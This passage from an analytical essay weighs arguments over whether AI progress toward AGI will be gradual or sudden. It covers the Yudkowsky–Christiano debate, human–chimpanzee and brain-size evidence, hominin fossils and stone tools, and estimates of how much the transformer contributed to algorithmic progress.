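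There was also a near miss in the Middle Ages. World output doubled in the 300 years after 1300, and it had not doubled in the 1,200 years before that. But it had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Output fell between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later doubling was recovery.

The Industrial Revolution isn't on the list because, although growth sped up enormously, the economy went through doublings of intermediate length on the way, which is the pattern Christiano expects from AI. The beginnings of farming would still be a precedent of sorts for a fast takeoff. Both results are weak evidence, since there are no measurements of world output from 4000 BC. In May 2020 AI Impacts also added a note that the spreadsheet behind the study was temporarily wrong, and the note was still there after the page's last update that September.

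### What would count as evidence before AGI

Yudkowsky and Christiano spent much of their conversation looking for something to bet on. They considered Codex, a programming model OpenAI had just released. Christiano expected its income to quickly reach some level below $10 million a year, and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it improved massively within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. Coding assistants have since become very widely used, but that alone doesn't favour either man's view.

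They then considered betting on how income from Codex would grow. Christiano would win if it rose as a smooth exponential, and Yudkowsky if its growth was jumpier. Both saw problems with this bet. Programmers might take up a suddenly better tool only gradually, which would hide a jump in its ability. Competition could also keep a company's income far below the value of what it sold. They did not agree on a bet.

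Christiano's other suggestion was that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe, which he thought very likely. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic, but he agreed that 10% growth clearly due to AI would sound much more like Christiano's forecast coming true, though he said it was also possible under his own model. He added that he would be mildly surprised if, ten years later, AI was a big deal but there was still no AGI.

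Revenue from general-purpose AI is a more gradual test. In his later comment on *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, Christiano wrote that a slow takeoff was very likely if that revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars a year before AI transformed the world. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, whether takeoff was slow would depend heavily on how one valued speculative investment in AI. Each step up should make his view somewhat more probable, because he predicts every step, while Yudkowsky's view doesn't specifically predict any of them. People who think AGI needs a method nobody has found can reply that sales of other software are weak evidence about AGI, though this becomes harder to defend as that software does more of the world's work.

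Early evidence for Yudkowsky's view is harder to find, because he expects the decisive threshold to come shortly before the end. He asked Christiano what they might observe sooner that would fit it. Christiano tentatively suggested that machine learning might run into obstacles on the way to human-level performance, or that there might be a jump in some area people care about, though he noted that Yudkowsky didn't seem to expect many of those. Yudkowsky's case would still be stronger if a product went from worthless to hugely profitable in a lightly regulated business, where slow approval couldn't have held back its predecessors. It would also be stronger if a small team used a method the best-funded laboratories had neglected to overtake them on a task they were already trying hard to do. Slow economic growth wouldn't help much by itself, because we would also see it if AI wasn't very good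 yet.

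## Humans, chimpanzees and brain size

Yudkowsky's comparison of humans with chimpanzees is also the first argument in AI Impacts' catalogue, where it is called "hominid variation". (Hominids are the great apes, including humans and their extinct relatives.) The next entry, "brain scaling", is the argument that the difference comes from brain size, since human brains are about three times as large as those of other great apes. AI Impacts judges the two entries together, concluding that the argument seems weak but that further research could make it compelling.

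People who use the argument seldom write out all of its steps. It needs something like these:

1. Humans have far more power over the world than chimpanzees or earlier hominins. (Hominins are the species on our side of the split from chimpanzees.)
2. The split happened only about six million years ago, so the differences in brain design must be small.
3. Those small differences made individual humans far more intelligent, and this intelligence is the source of human power.
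4. Natural selection had favoured intelligence of this kind all along, so its late and sudden rise reflects how intelligence depends on brain design.
5. AI systems are enough like brains, and AI research is enough like evolution, for the same thing to happen again.
6. Therefore, at some point near human level, a small improvement in AI will bring a huge gain in what it can do.

The brain-scaling version adds that the decisive difference was size, and concludes that a few times more computing power could be enough.

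### What natural selection favoured

In his 2018 essay, Christiano argued that chimpanzees are bad at technology because natural selection never favoured chimpanzees that were good at it. Designing tools, doing science and accumulating culture have little to do with a chimpanzee's daily problems, so there might be simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at these things but that selection hasn't favoured. When a species' circumstances change, selection can start to favour a trait it didn't favour before, and the trait can then improve very fast. Christiano doesn't expect this to happen to AI research as a whole, because developers are always trying to make their systems useful. He adds that features of ordinary technology that nobody is trying to improve also change abruptly all the time.

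Christiano argues that natural selection can't favour skills that will matter only to distant descendants. This answers a possible objection that selection always favours reproductive success, which human intelligence has greatly increased. Culture also benefits groups much more than individuals. Someone who teaches a neighbour to make a spear gains little by it, so selection for teaching is weak even if the whole group would thrive.

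AI Impacts makes a similar reply. Selection favoured prospering physically and socially in the short term, and the group thinks it quite unclear that humans are disproportionately better at this than earlier hominins were. It infers that someone who aimed for human-like success from the start could make a humanlike but somewhat worse agent with a chimpanzee-sized brain.

Christiano also put a limit on how strongly the human case can support the view that intelligence is inherently jumpy. Let *s* be the probability that his story is right, and that a change in what selection favoured would have produced the gap between chimpanzees and humans whether intelligence improves smoothly or in jumps. We would then see the gap with a probability of at least *s* if intelligence normally improves smoothly and at most 1 if it is inherently jumpy, so seeing the gap can multiply the odds that it is jumpy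 by at most 1/*s*. Someone who starts with a 10% probability that intelligence is jumpy and gives Christiano's story a 50% chance should end up no higher than 18%. If they give the story only a 10% chance, the limit is 53%.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky answers that chimpanzees are useless because they aren't general. Building a nuclear plant takes physics, chemistry, metallurgy and other subjects that no animal's ancestors dealt with, so selection couldn't have prepared a species for each one separately. It favoured humans who could chip handaxes, make water pouches and outwit each other, and the resulting brains could also build nuclear plants. Natural selection adds genes slowly, so not many can separate us from an ape that had only the genes an ape needs. Yudkowsky concludes that a small addition to such a design can bring ability in many subjects at once, whether or not selection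 favoured that outcome.

He accepted that AI might follow a somewhat different path, because developers do aim for generality. He thought that GPT-3, an early large language model, and MuZero, a game-playing system, had already gained a weirdly shallow generality by absorbing simple patterns from enormous amounts of data. But he complained that Christiano had only shown that evolution's circumstances were different, and had then gone back to assuming smooth progress without working out what curve the new circumstances would produce.

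This is a fair complaint, but the human case doesn't supply a curve for AI progress either. It shows that a modest change to an ape's brain can eventually have enormous consequences, but there could still have been useful designs in between, and people looking for such designs might find them.

### Whether developers could miss something simple

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo says he thinks Christiano's reply depends on two claims. The first is that simple changes could have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. The second is that people will continually pursue all the simple but powerful changes to their AI systems. Ngo gave the first a 50% chance of being true and the second 30%, though he found both hard to define. If the claims were independent, the chance that both are true would be 15%. He still moved only slightly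 towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because he thought these questions covered a small part of what determines its speed.

Chimpanzees have fairly good memories and social skills, but they have no language and seriously lack other cultural skills. Ngo considered three possible explanations:

- Cultural skills aren't very useful to an animal that is well below human level in other respects (40%).
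- Such skills would be useful, but selection doesn't favour them directly (45%).
- They are too complex for an animal with lesser abilities to acquire (15%).

Only the selection explanation supports Christiano's view. The other two, with a combined 55%, suggest that important abilities become available or worthwhile quite suddenly once a mind is good enough at other things.

Ngo cites experiments by Lewis and Laland on how the value of culture depends on accurate copying. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the first failure comes on average at attempt number 1/(1 − *p*), which is the 10th attempt at 90% accuracy, the 20th at 95% and the 100th at 99%. In a crude model of a whole culture, where each generation invents one skill and loses a fraction 1 − *p* of those it inherited, the number of skills also levels off at 1/(1 − *p*). A steady improvement in copying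 would therefore bring small gains for a long time and very large ones as *p* approached 1. However, some skills are much easier to copy than others, so a species could gain skills gradually as its copying improved, starting with the easy ones.

Ngo also doubts that evolution would have gone so long without selecting for useful cultural skills. Language faces special obstacles, because a speaker needs a listener and the listener needs some protection against lies. But animals have evolved many kinds of altruism despite similar obstacles, perhaps by starting with close relatives. He still gave the explanation about selection the highest probability, because he could imagine a few thousand years of deliberate breeding producing chimpanzees with useful cultural skills.

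Ngo thinks people can overlook simple, powerful ideas for a long time. His example is the AI field's dismissal of neural networks after Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons*. Christiano could reply that people presumably overlook good ideas in other technologies too, yet AI Impacts found that large jumps are rare there. Ngo answers that AI is unusual because training algorithms do most of the detailed design, so researchers don't understand the resulting networks well and can more easily miss important insights.

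Growing computing power might also make a late insight more valuable. If insight and computing power substitute for each other, steady growth in computing smooths out the effects of irregular insights, but if they complement each other, an idea that would have brought a large gain on small computers could bring a much larger one on big computers. Ngo tentatively thinks AI research has moved towards the complementary case. By AI Impacts' measure, though, delay makes the jump larger only if the idea's proportional gain increases with computing power. On an exponential trend, an idea that always doubles performance is worth the same number of years of progress whenever it arrives.

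Ngo's last point is that developers may want useful systems, but they often train for whatever they can easily measure and hope that the skills will generalize, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. A single training run can then resemble evolution, in that usefulness is a by-product. Christiano had already accepted that this could happen in single runs but thought it didn't happen to the field as a whole, and Ngo agrees that it doesn't seem to have so far. Developers compare the finished systems and keep building on the more useful ones. To do this, they only need to recognize usefulness, which natural selection couldn't do for culture.

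Ngo also gives a reason to expect smoother progress in AI than in animals. A person can make up for an AI system's missing skills, so a system that does only half of a job may still be valuable, whereas a wild animal has to do everything for itself.

### Tests on apes and toddlers

AI Impacts named three questions that could settle the matter. The first is whether individual humans are radically superior to apes on particular measures of mental ability, and whether evolution could have been selecting for those abilities. The second is how much of human success such ability explains, compared with, for example, an ability to share innovations. The third is how human brain size relates quantitatively to intelligence or important skills.

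In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who had been talking for about a year. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tasks over several days. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or telling which of two quantities was larger. The other six were social, such as following someone's gaze or learning a solution from a demonstration.

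On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees were right about 68% of the time, and the orangutans about 59%. On the social tasks, the children were right about 74% of the time, while both ape species scored between 33% and 36%. The chimpanzees beat the children at using a stick to reach a reward and at adding quantities. The children did better when they had to work out a cause before acting. Herrmann and colleagues think human children have special skills for learning from other people, which give them access to all the knowledge in their culture. They concluded that humans don't simply have more general intelligence than apes.

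These figures don't compare the two species on equal terms. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, four times the age of the toddlers they matched on the physical tasks. The experimenter was always human, which may have helped the children, especially on the social tasks. Chimpanzees may also understand more about others than their scores indicate. According to *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, they look in anticipation at the place where someone wrongly believes an object is hidden.

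Human adults are far better than chimpanzees at reasoning about the physical world. Herrmann and colleagues attribute this largely to culture, and expect that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human mental skills. But their experiment can't separate the effects of culture from those of growing up, because the children still had years of brain development ahead of them.

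Learning from others may also make individuals cleverer over evolutionary time. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared the problem-solving of Sumatran orangutans with that of their Bornean relatives, which are more solitary in the wild. The Sumatrans did better, even though the zoos kept both species in similar conditions. This fits the idea that a species with more opportunities to learn socially evolves to solve problems better alone. If that is right, individual ability and shared innovations each contribute to the other, so AI Impacts' question about them has no simple answer.

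### Brain size and ability

A child of two and a half already has a brain more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's. If size alone produced general intelligence, the children should have had an advantage over chimpanzees on the physical tasks, but they did not.

Results from other animals also cast doubt on a simple relation between brain size and ability. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons. Their brains are much smaller than an ape's, but their results were largely comparable to those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens, whose brains are smaller still, also performed similarly to great apes.

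Brain size may matter less than the brain-scaling argument requires. The tests may also be too crude to detect differences between species, which would make them weaker evidence that toddlers and chimpanzees are alike. They aren't completely insensitive, since they did distinguish chimpanzees from orangutans.

The extinct hominin *Homo floresiensis* comes close to the humanlike agent with a small brain that AI Impacts thought possible. It lived on the Indonesian island of Flores between about 100,000 and 50,000 years ago and had a brain of around 430 cubic centimetres, similar to a great ape's. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, it could nevertheless make sophisticated tools. However, its ancestors may have had larger brains. If so, a small brain may be enough to run a humanlike mind, even though a larger one was needed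 for that mind to evolve.

None of this provides the quantitative relation that AI Impacts asked for. Brain size also correlates with intelligence among living people, but differences between people are a separate matter from the gap between species.

### How hominin brains grew

The gap between living chimpanzees and living humans looks abrupt partly because the species in between are extinct. Their skulls show how brain size changed as humans evolved.

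Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analysed the brain volumes of 285 fossil hominins. Many fossils have uncertain ages, body weights or species, so they ran each model 1,000 times with different plausible values and family trees. After allowing for body weight, they found that brains grew within species over time, and they detected no extra growth from the formation of new species. The growth also sped up in later species. They call the overall pattern gradual but accelerating, and reject the idea that brains grew in brief bursts separated by long periods without change.

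In *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, Gingerich (2022) found a more stepwise pattern. He combined 14 earlier studies into a series of 233 fossils covering 3.2 million years, and averaged brain size over periods of 100,000 years. Brain size barely changed until about 2 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, levelled off until 700,000 years ago, and then grew again until about 10,000 years ago. The dates of these changes are uncertain by several hundred thousand years. Unlike Püschel and colleagues, Gingerich didn't adjust for body size or separate growth within species from differences between them, which may explain part of the disagreement.

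Other researchers disagree as well. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* describes the expansion as uneven, with repeated periods of stasis. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* finds that the human brain is 238% larger than expected for a primate of our weight, but that it reached this size through progressive shifts over several million years.

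Even in the stepwise account, brain size did not grow suddenly from one generation to the next. Gingerich's shorter period of growth lasted half a million years, or 20,000 generations of 25 years. Over his whole series, the average rate is 0.416 natural-log units per million years, at which brain size takes about 2.6 million years to triple. So the fossils support an argument for a jump only if smooth growth in brain size produced a sudden change in ability.

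### When culture began to accumulate

Stone tools are the best surviving evidence of such a change. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, looked for the point at which tools became too complex for people to have made them without building on earlier generations' discoveries. They counted the steps involved in making each kind of tool, and compared the counts with what is achievable without cumulative culture. The counts, which come from ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024), can be set beside Gingerich's dates for brain growth:

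| Years ago | Steps in making a stone tool | Brain size |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million to 1.8 million | 1 to 6 | flat until 2 million years ago, then growing |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 | 4 to 7 | growing until 1.5 million years ago, flat until 700,000 |
| 600,000 onwards | 5 to 18 | growing until about 10,000 years ago, then slightly smaller |

The longest sequence gained only one step over more than a million years and then more than doubled. This looks more like a threshold than any of the other biological evidence. The first period is consistent with hominins working things out for themselves, as *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* also suggests. Some archaeologists, however, think cumulative culture began with the stone tools of 2.6 million years ago. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* dates the earliest evidence of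 cumulative culture to between about 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, when hominins made tools that modern volunteers find hard or impossible to learn to make by observation alone.

The change may have been less sharp than it looks in the table. Each row covers hundreds of thousands of years, and most wooden tools have rotted away. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) describes a long series of additions, including handaxes by about 1.75 million years ago, fire no later than 780,000 years ago, and wooden spears by 400,000 years ago. Key thinks the transitions between technologies were gradual and overlapping.

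Key also gives reasons to think that selection favoured tool use long before the late increase in complexity. For example, by 1.42 million years ago *Homo erectus* had a bony projection that steadies the hand under heavy loads. This projection may have made handaxes possible, or heavy use of handaxes may have favoured it. So Christiano's claim that selection didn't favour technology fits chimpanzees much better than it fits later hominins. But once selection favoured technology, progress took more than a million years and produced many useful intermediate tools, as he would expect.

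The greatest increase in human power came later still. Farming, cities and industry all appeared in the last 12,000 years or so, when brains had stopped growing and were, if anything, shrinking slightly. Yudkowsky can reply that the brain was already general enough by then and that people needed time to use it. This is plausible, but it means that individual intelligence and power rose at very different times, so a sudden rise in power is poor evidence of a sudden rise in intelligence.

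### What more hardware could do

AI Impacts has another objection to the brain-scaling argument. If more hardware brings outsized gains, developers should already be using a lot of it by the time AI reaches any given level. A jump would require them to leave a cheap improvement unused for years and then adopt it all at once. The group saw no reason to expect this unless another jump came first, such as the discovery of an algorithm that made the extra hardware worthwhile.

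Evolution was more likely than AI developers are to leave such gains unused. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so a larger brain had to help survival or reproduction enough to make up for that in every generation, while a company can buy computers in the hope of profits years later.

The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, restates the argument without claiming that the brain changed suddenly. According to its page *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, the main anatomical difference is that human brains are three or four times as large as chimpanzees', and our ancestors' brains grew gradually. A huge difference in ability still emerged, from which Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intelligence probably has at least one threshold. They say nobody knows what that threshold was or how close AI is to another. An AI three or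 four times as large might cross the next one, or crossing it might take an entirely new design and a decade of research.

The website also points out how quickly AI systems have grown. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. An unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion, which would make it more than a thousand times as large as GPT-2 after four years. That would be six triplings, at an average of seven or eight months each. Parameters aren't brain tissue, but this growth shows that AI can make up a difference in scale like the one between chimpanzee and human brains in less than a year.

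If every tripling brought a change as great as the one from chimpanzee to human, as a simple version of the argument implies, language models would have gone through six such changes in four years. They improved enormously in that time, but not by that much. Someone who believes in a single threshold can always say that it lies at a later tripling. Each tripling without a sudden change makes this a little less likely but doesn't rule it out.

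### An AI that starts with human culture

The argument is right that humans are more powerful than chimpanzees despite having similar brains. But individual intelligence only partly explains human power, much of which came from accumulated culture. The argument also assumes that selection favoured human-like intelligence all along, which looks wrong for most of evolutionary history. It looks more nearly right for the last two or three million years, but the record from that period shows long sequences of intermediate brains and tools. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether AI research will repeat what happened to our ancestors, and AI's training on human culture is a strong reason to doubt that it will.

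Most of what a chimpanzee learns is lost when it dies, because its offspring inherit its genes but pick up only a few of its habits. Early hominins were probably limited in a similar way, because they had little knowledge worth copying, so they gained little from copying well, and without good copying their knowledge couldn't build up. Once culture and the ability to learn it both began to improve, each could speed up the other. Püschel and colleagues mention this kind of feedback as a possible reason brain growth accelerated.

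Language models never went through that stage. Their training data include a large part of what people have written, and developers have always rewarded them for making better use of it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept on their book's website that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI as they did for humans, because AI systems had some knowledge of both from the start. Pope goes further in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* and denies that the human case supports a sudden leap. He is replying to the argument that evolution built human minds that then improved much faster than evolution could improve them, and that AI training will likewise produce something inside a system that improves faster than training can improve it.

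If AI progress did jump, starting with human culture could still make the jump worse. Humans took many thousands of years to invent farming and science, whereas an AI that suddenly learned to make full use of human knowledge would already have all of it available. The apes in Herrmann and colleagues' study had grown up in close contact with people without acquiring human abilities, so access to culture isn't enough to produce them. It therefore matters whether AI systems learn to use culture gradually, and so far they mostly have. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves note that the length of the tasks AI can complete has followed a roughly exponential curve for several years, though they think AI progress looks jumpier from other points of view.

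AI may have bottlenecks that humans never had. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that poor long-term memory and an inability to keep learning may be holding AI systems back, and that something might "click" once developers fix these problems. This idea is easier to test than that of an unknown threshold. If adding lasting memory to an otherwise unchanged model suddenly made it much better at many tasks that developers had already been working hard on, the human case would look like a better guide to AI than it does now. The human case would look like a worse guide if partial fixes kept bringing partial gains.

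## A single key algorithm

The suggestion that AI might "click" once developers fix a weakness or two resembles the argument that AI Impacts calls "one algorithm". In this argument, intelligence, or something close enough to it, is a simple and valuable technology. People may discover a simple technology in very few steps, perhaps only one, and if it is also valuable, each step should bring a lot of progress at once.

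AI Impacts lists some reasons to think intelligence is simple. Evolution found it fairly quickly, though that depends on how one reads the evidence about apes and early humans. Some people find it conceivable that the mental moves needed for Go, plus some way to navigate many different subjects, are nearly all one needs for a large class of intellectual work. Finally, deep learning, which trains the many-layered neural networks behind most current AI, may already be the key algorithm and need only adjustment and more hardware.

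The forecast depends on whether anyone has the algorithm yet. If nobody has, there may be a jump when somebody finds it. If deep learning is the algorithm, researchers probably just need enough hardware to run it. That would normally suggest continuous progress, although AI Impacts notes that some people expect a jump in this case too.

AI Impacts finds the argument weak because society has invented many simple things, yet large jumps are rare. One could reply that intelligence is simpler than all of those inventions, but the group knows of no strong reason to believe that. It would find the argument compelling if such a reason emerged and if its search had also missed a tendency for very simple inventions to cause jumps.

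This reply covers simplicity but mostly leaves out value. Most simple inventions aren't worth much, so nobody would expect them to break an important trend. A better test would be to count jumps among inventions that were both simple and extremely valuable, which AI Impacts hasn't done.

### Secret ingredients, universality and understanding

Christiano's 2018 essay rejected several versions of this idea. One is that AGI needs a secret ingredient that turns AI from feeble to overwhelming. He thought this pattern was historically uncommon. Past AI applications, which he considered the closest analogies to AGI, had depended relatively little on key insights. He asked people who disagreed for their best examples.

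In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky's examples include humans and chimpanzees, fission weapons, the Wright brothers' use of a wind tunnel, the Go program AlphaGo, the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 2 is a good example of one organization leaping ahead, but not of one simple idea. By Yudkowsky's own account, it combined many pieces that had precedents elsewhere, and DeepMind's advantage was knowing how to put them together.

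Another version concerns universality, the ability to keep learning without limit, given enough time. An AI just below this threshold might get stuck, while one just above it could eventually learn anything. Christiano replied that if universality is so useful, developers will accept slower or more expensive systems to get it as early as possible, so the first universal systems will be weak. He suspected that people could already build one but hadn't bothered because it would be very slow.

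Yudkowsky called it "very plausibly true" that universality would first appear in something weaker than a human. But he didn't see why it should then take years to get anywhere interesting if the developers, excited by the result, gave the system a hundred times more computing power. The first universal system might also have abilities that our ape ancestors lacked when they began to think deeply, such as writing code and doing exact arithmetic. The objection is fair because Christiano's argument again leaves open how long the weaker AI would stay weak.

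In a third version, understanding "clicks" because everything in the world is connected, so a mind might go quickly from understanding very little to understanding nearly everything. Christiano said he didn't yet understand this argument and was unsure whether it had any merit. Yudkowsky said it wasn't his argument and repeated his point that human brains are far more general than the tasks evolution selected them for. He added that one could say a whole bunch of things clicked simultaneously between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

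### Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm

Much of this debate took place before language models became widely useful, but Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, makes a current case for a missing algorithm in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He thinks language models will never become AGI, however much developers scale them up or train them further. By AGI he means AI that could, for instance, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. He expects AGI to come from a different kind of learning algorithm, a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found.

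Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. It has about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each, and he regards it as more or less one uniform learning algorithm. Its design has to fit in a fairly small genome, yet it enabled people to invent farming, computers and rockets. Neuroscientists have published dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but no simulation based on them can do anything like what the cortex does. So at least one powerful learning algorithm exists that AI researchers don't know.

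Byrnes concedes that people rarely overlook a very profitable breakthrough for years, but gives some exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and arguably nuclear chain reactions. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics with a million-dollar prize. Its proof might still turn out to be elegant.

He guesses that this algorithm could train a human-level system from scratch on one gaming graphics card, using less than a thousandth of the computing power that went into GPT-4. He thinks that once the new approach is clearly relevant to AGI, reaching superintelligence might take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. In the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, which assumes that language models lead to superintelligence, the same progress takes millions of person-years. He estimates that the new approach would go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence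 in two years or less, and this estimate doesn't depend on AI improving itself.

Byrnes's reason is that language models imitate human writing, which makes them useful early but leaves it unclear how they could get far beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to reach human understanding by itself, so most of the difficulty would come before it was useful. After that, developers could add more artificial neurons, run the system faster and make copies of it. He argues that anyone who expects a slow takeoff has to name something that would hold the system back for years at that stage while still letting it do impressive things, and he can't think of anything that would.

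### What his critics expect instead

In a reply to the post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says he expects researchers to find an inefficient version of the algorithm first and to take a while to make it efficient. The first version might need a thousand times as much computing power as the best one. Somebody with a very large cluster could use it long before the algorithm ran on a gaming card. He thinks that more than a year before then, somebody would already have a system that could do big parts of AI research.

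Greenblatt also doubts that a simple core implies fast development. A 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, he says, but building them took many years of research. People could also combine a new approach with language models, or train it partly by imitation, even though brains don't learn that way. Either would make it useful earlier and at a lower level of ability. He grants that everything might suddenly come together as Byrnes describes, but thinks it unlikely.

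This reply is more specific than the general rule that a worse version comes first, because it gives a reason for the delay. But it fails if the first versions don't work at any scale, because more computing power then can't make up for a poor algorithm.

Other commenters on *Foom & Doom 1* questioned the evidence from the brain. One pointed out that several rival designs, such as Mamba and RWKV, match transformers but don't substantially exceed them, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Another answered that the designs might all share a limitation of the overall approach. A third, who had worked on models of the basal ganglia, thought that the cortex and the transformer do roughly the same type of thing, and that language models lack equivalents of the brain structures beneath the cortex. In that case, AGI might be a language model with some extra parts.

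Byrnes and one commenter also disagreed about timing. Byrnes thinks the new approach will probably take 5 to 25 years. The commenter saw no reason to expect it within ten, since neuroscience is an old field and hasn't found the brain's algorithm, if there is one. Someone else replied that computing power has only recently become cheap enough for many people to experiment at the scale of a human lifetime's thinking. They estimated the cost at roughly $200,000 and falling.

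### Hanson's view that ability is mostly content

Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on this subject in 2008, holds nearly the opposite view. He thinks a mind's ability comes mainly from a huge number of separate pieces of knowledge and skill, and much less from its overall design. Nobody can acquire all of these in one step. A team with a brilliant new algorithm would still have to gather what everyone else had accumulated, and would probably find it easier to trade for it.

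Byrnes would answer that a good enough learner can pick up the content on its own. He writes that there are eight billion copies of basically one human brain design, and that if one of them wants to do industrial design, it can work out how. He and Hanson could therefore agree that content matters but disagree about how long it takes to learn. Byrnes expects training to adult human level to take a couple of weeks.

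Language models offer some support to both sides. Yudkowsky thought in 2021 that events had supported his view over Hanson's, and that AGI might be even simpler to build than he had supposed. A single, fairly simple design now handles translation, programming and conversation, whereas a strong version of the content view might have predicted separate systems. But these models are useless without the enormous amount of human writing they learned from.

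Part of what people call algorithmic progress is also progress in content. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the term "probably a bit of a misnomer" because it usually covers anything that reduces the computing power needed for a given level of ability, including better data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) claims that data account for a large fraction of algorithmic progress, though he presents this as a judgment from experience, without detailed evidence.

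*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) compares GPT-2, which cost around $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, which matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks but costs about $73 to train. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might consist of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, but if they are about right, better data contributed more than better algorithms.

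### Where the gains in language models came from

Researchers have tried to measure how much of the progress in language models came from a few big ideas. They usually express an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. A new method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computing power has a gain of 10.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that better algorithms had brought a total gain of about 20,000-fold over nine years, with the transformer contributing a factor of about 7. Because gains multiply, the transformer's share of the total is log 7 / log 20,000, or about 20%, which would make it worth nearly two years of algorithmic progress. They warned that this might be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use more computing power effectively.

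Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older kind of network it replaced, grows with scale. They trained small versions of both at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a fairly poor level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. By extrapolation, the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at the scale of 2017, and it kept growing as developers trained larger models.

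They then estimated what each change was worth at the scale of 2023:

| Change | Gain at the scale of 2023 | Share of total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other improvements they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The second row is a correction that DeepMind researchers made in 2022, known as Chinchilla scaling. Developers had been making their models too large for the amount of training data they used. This mistake hardly mattered for small models but mattered a lot for large ones. The first two rows therefore both depend on scale, and together they account for 88% of the gain.

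The remaining improvements were small, and they overlapped. The gains from changes tested separately multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but when Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes, the gain over an LSTM at small scale was a factor of 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for someone training with only 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms may have improved by a factor of 20 in about ten years, less than hardware did.

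These figures are uncertain. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the estimates for 2023 are extrapolated very far, and small errors in the slope would change them a lot. LSTMs might also have done better with more tuning. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the usual estimate, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data and other untested changes may explain some of the difference. One of their smaller gains, a factor of 2 for models that use only some of their parts at a time, comes from other studies. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites estimates of 7 and 20 for the same change, again with larger gains at larger scales.

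### Whether the transformer was a jump

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress looks more "punctuated" than smooth trends suggest, with long periods of small refinements between rare changes of design. This seems to support the one-algorithm argument, since one fairly simple idea accounts for most of the progress they could explain.

But most of the gain came after the transformer was introduced, as developers increased their computing budgets several thousandfold. Combining the first two rows of the table gives a gain of 77 in 2017 and about 1,300 in 2023, so the transformer's advantage grew by roughly 60% a year. Someone who measured progress against LSTMs would have seen algorithms improve every year, while someone who measured it against transformers would have seen very little improvement, because developers were mostly getting more out of a change they had already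 made.

The initial jump can also be measured as AI Impacts does, in years of progress at the previous rate. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the computing power behind notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. If all other progress had come from that growth, a sudden 77-fold gain would equal about three years of progress. A ten-year jump would require a gain of more than a million-fold.

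The jump would have been larger if researchers had found the transformer later. A 1,300-fold gain in 2023 would have equaled about five years of progress. Ngo had this situation in mind when he suggested that growing computing power could make a late insight more valuable. However, Forethought points out that more computing power also makes such an idea harder to miss. By 2026, a badly built transformer might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100 rather than 1,000, but somebody would still notice. Forethought also thinks that greater scale may open up ideas quite unlike the earlier ones, in which case the transformer's gain is a poor guide to theirs.

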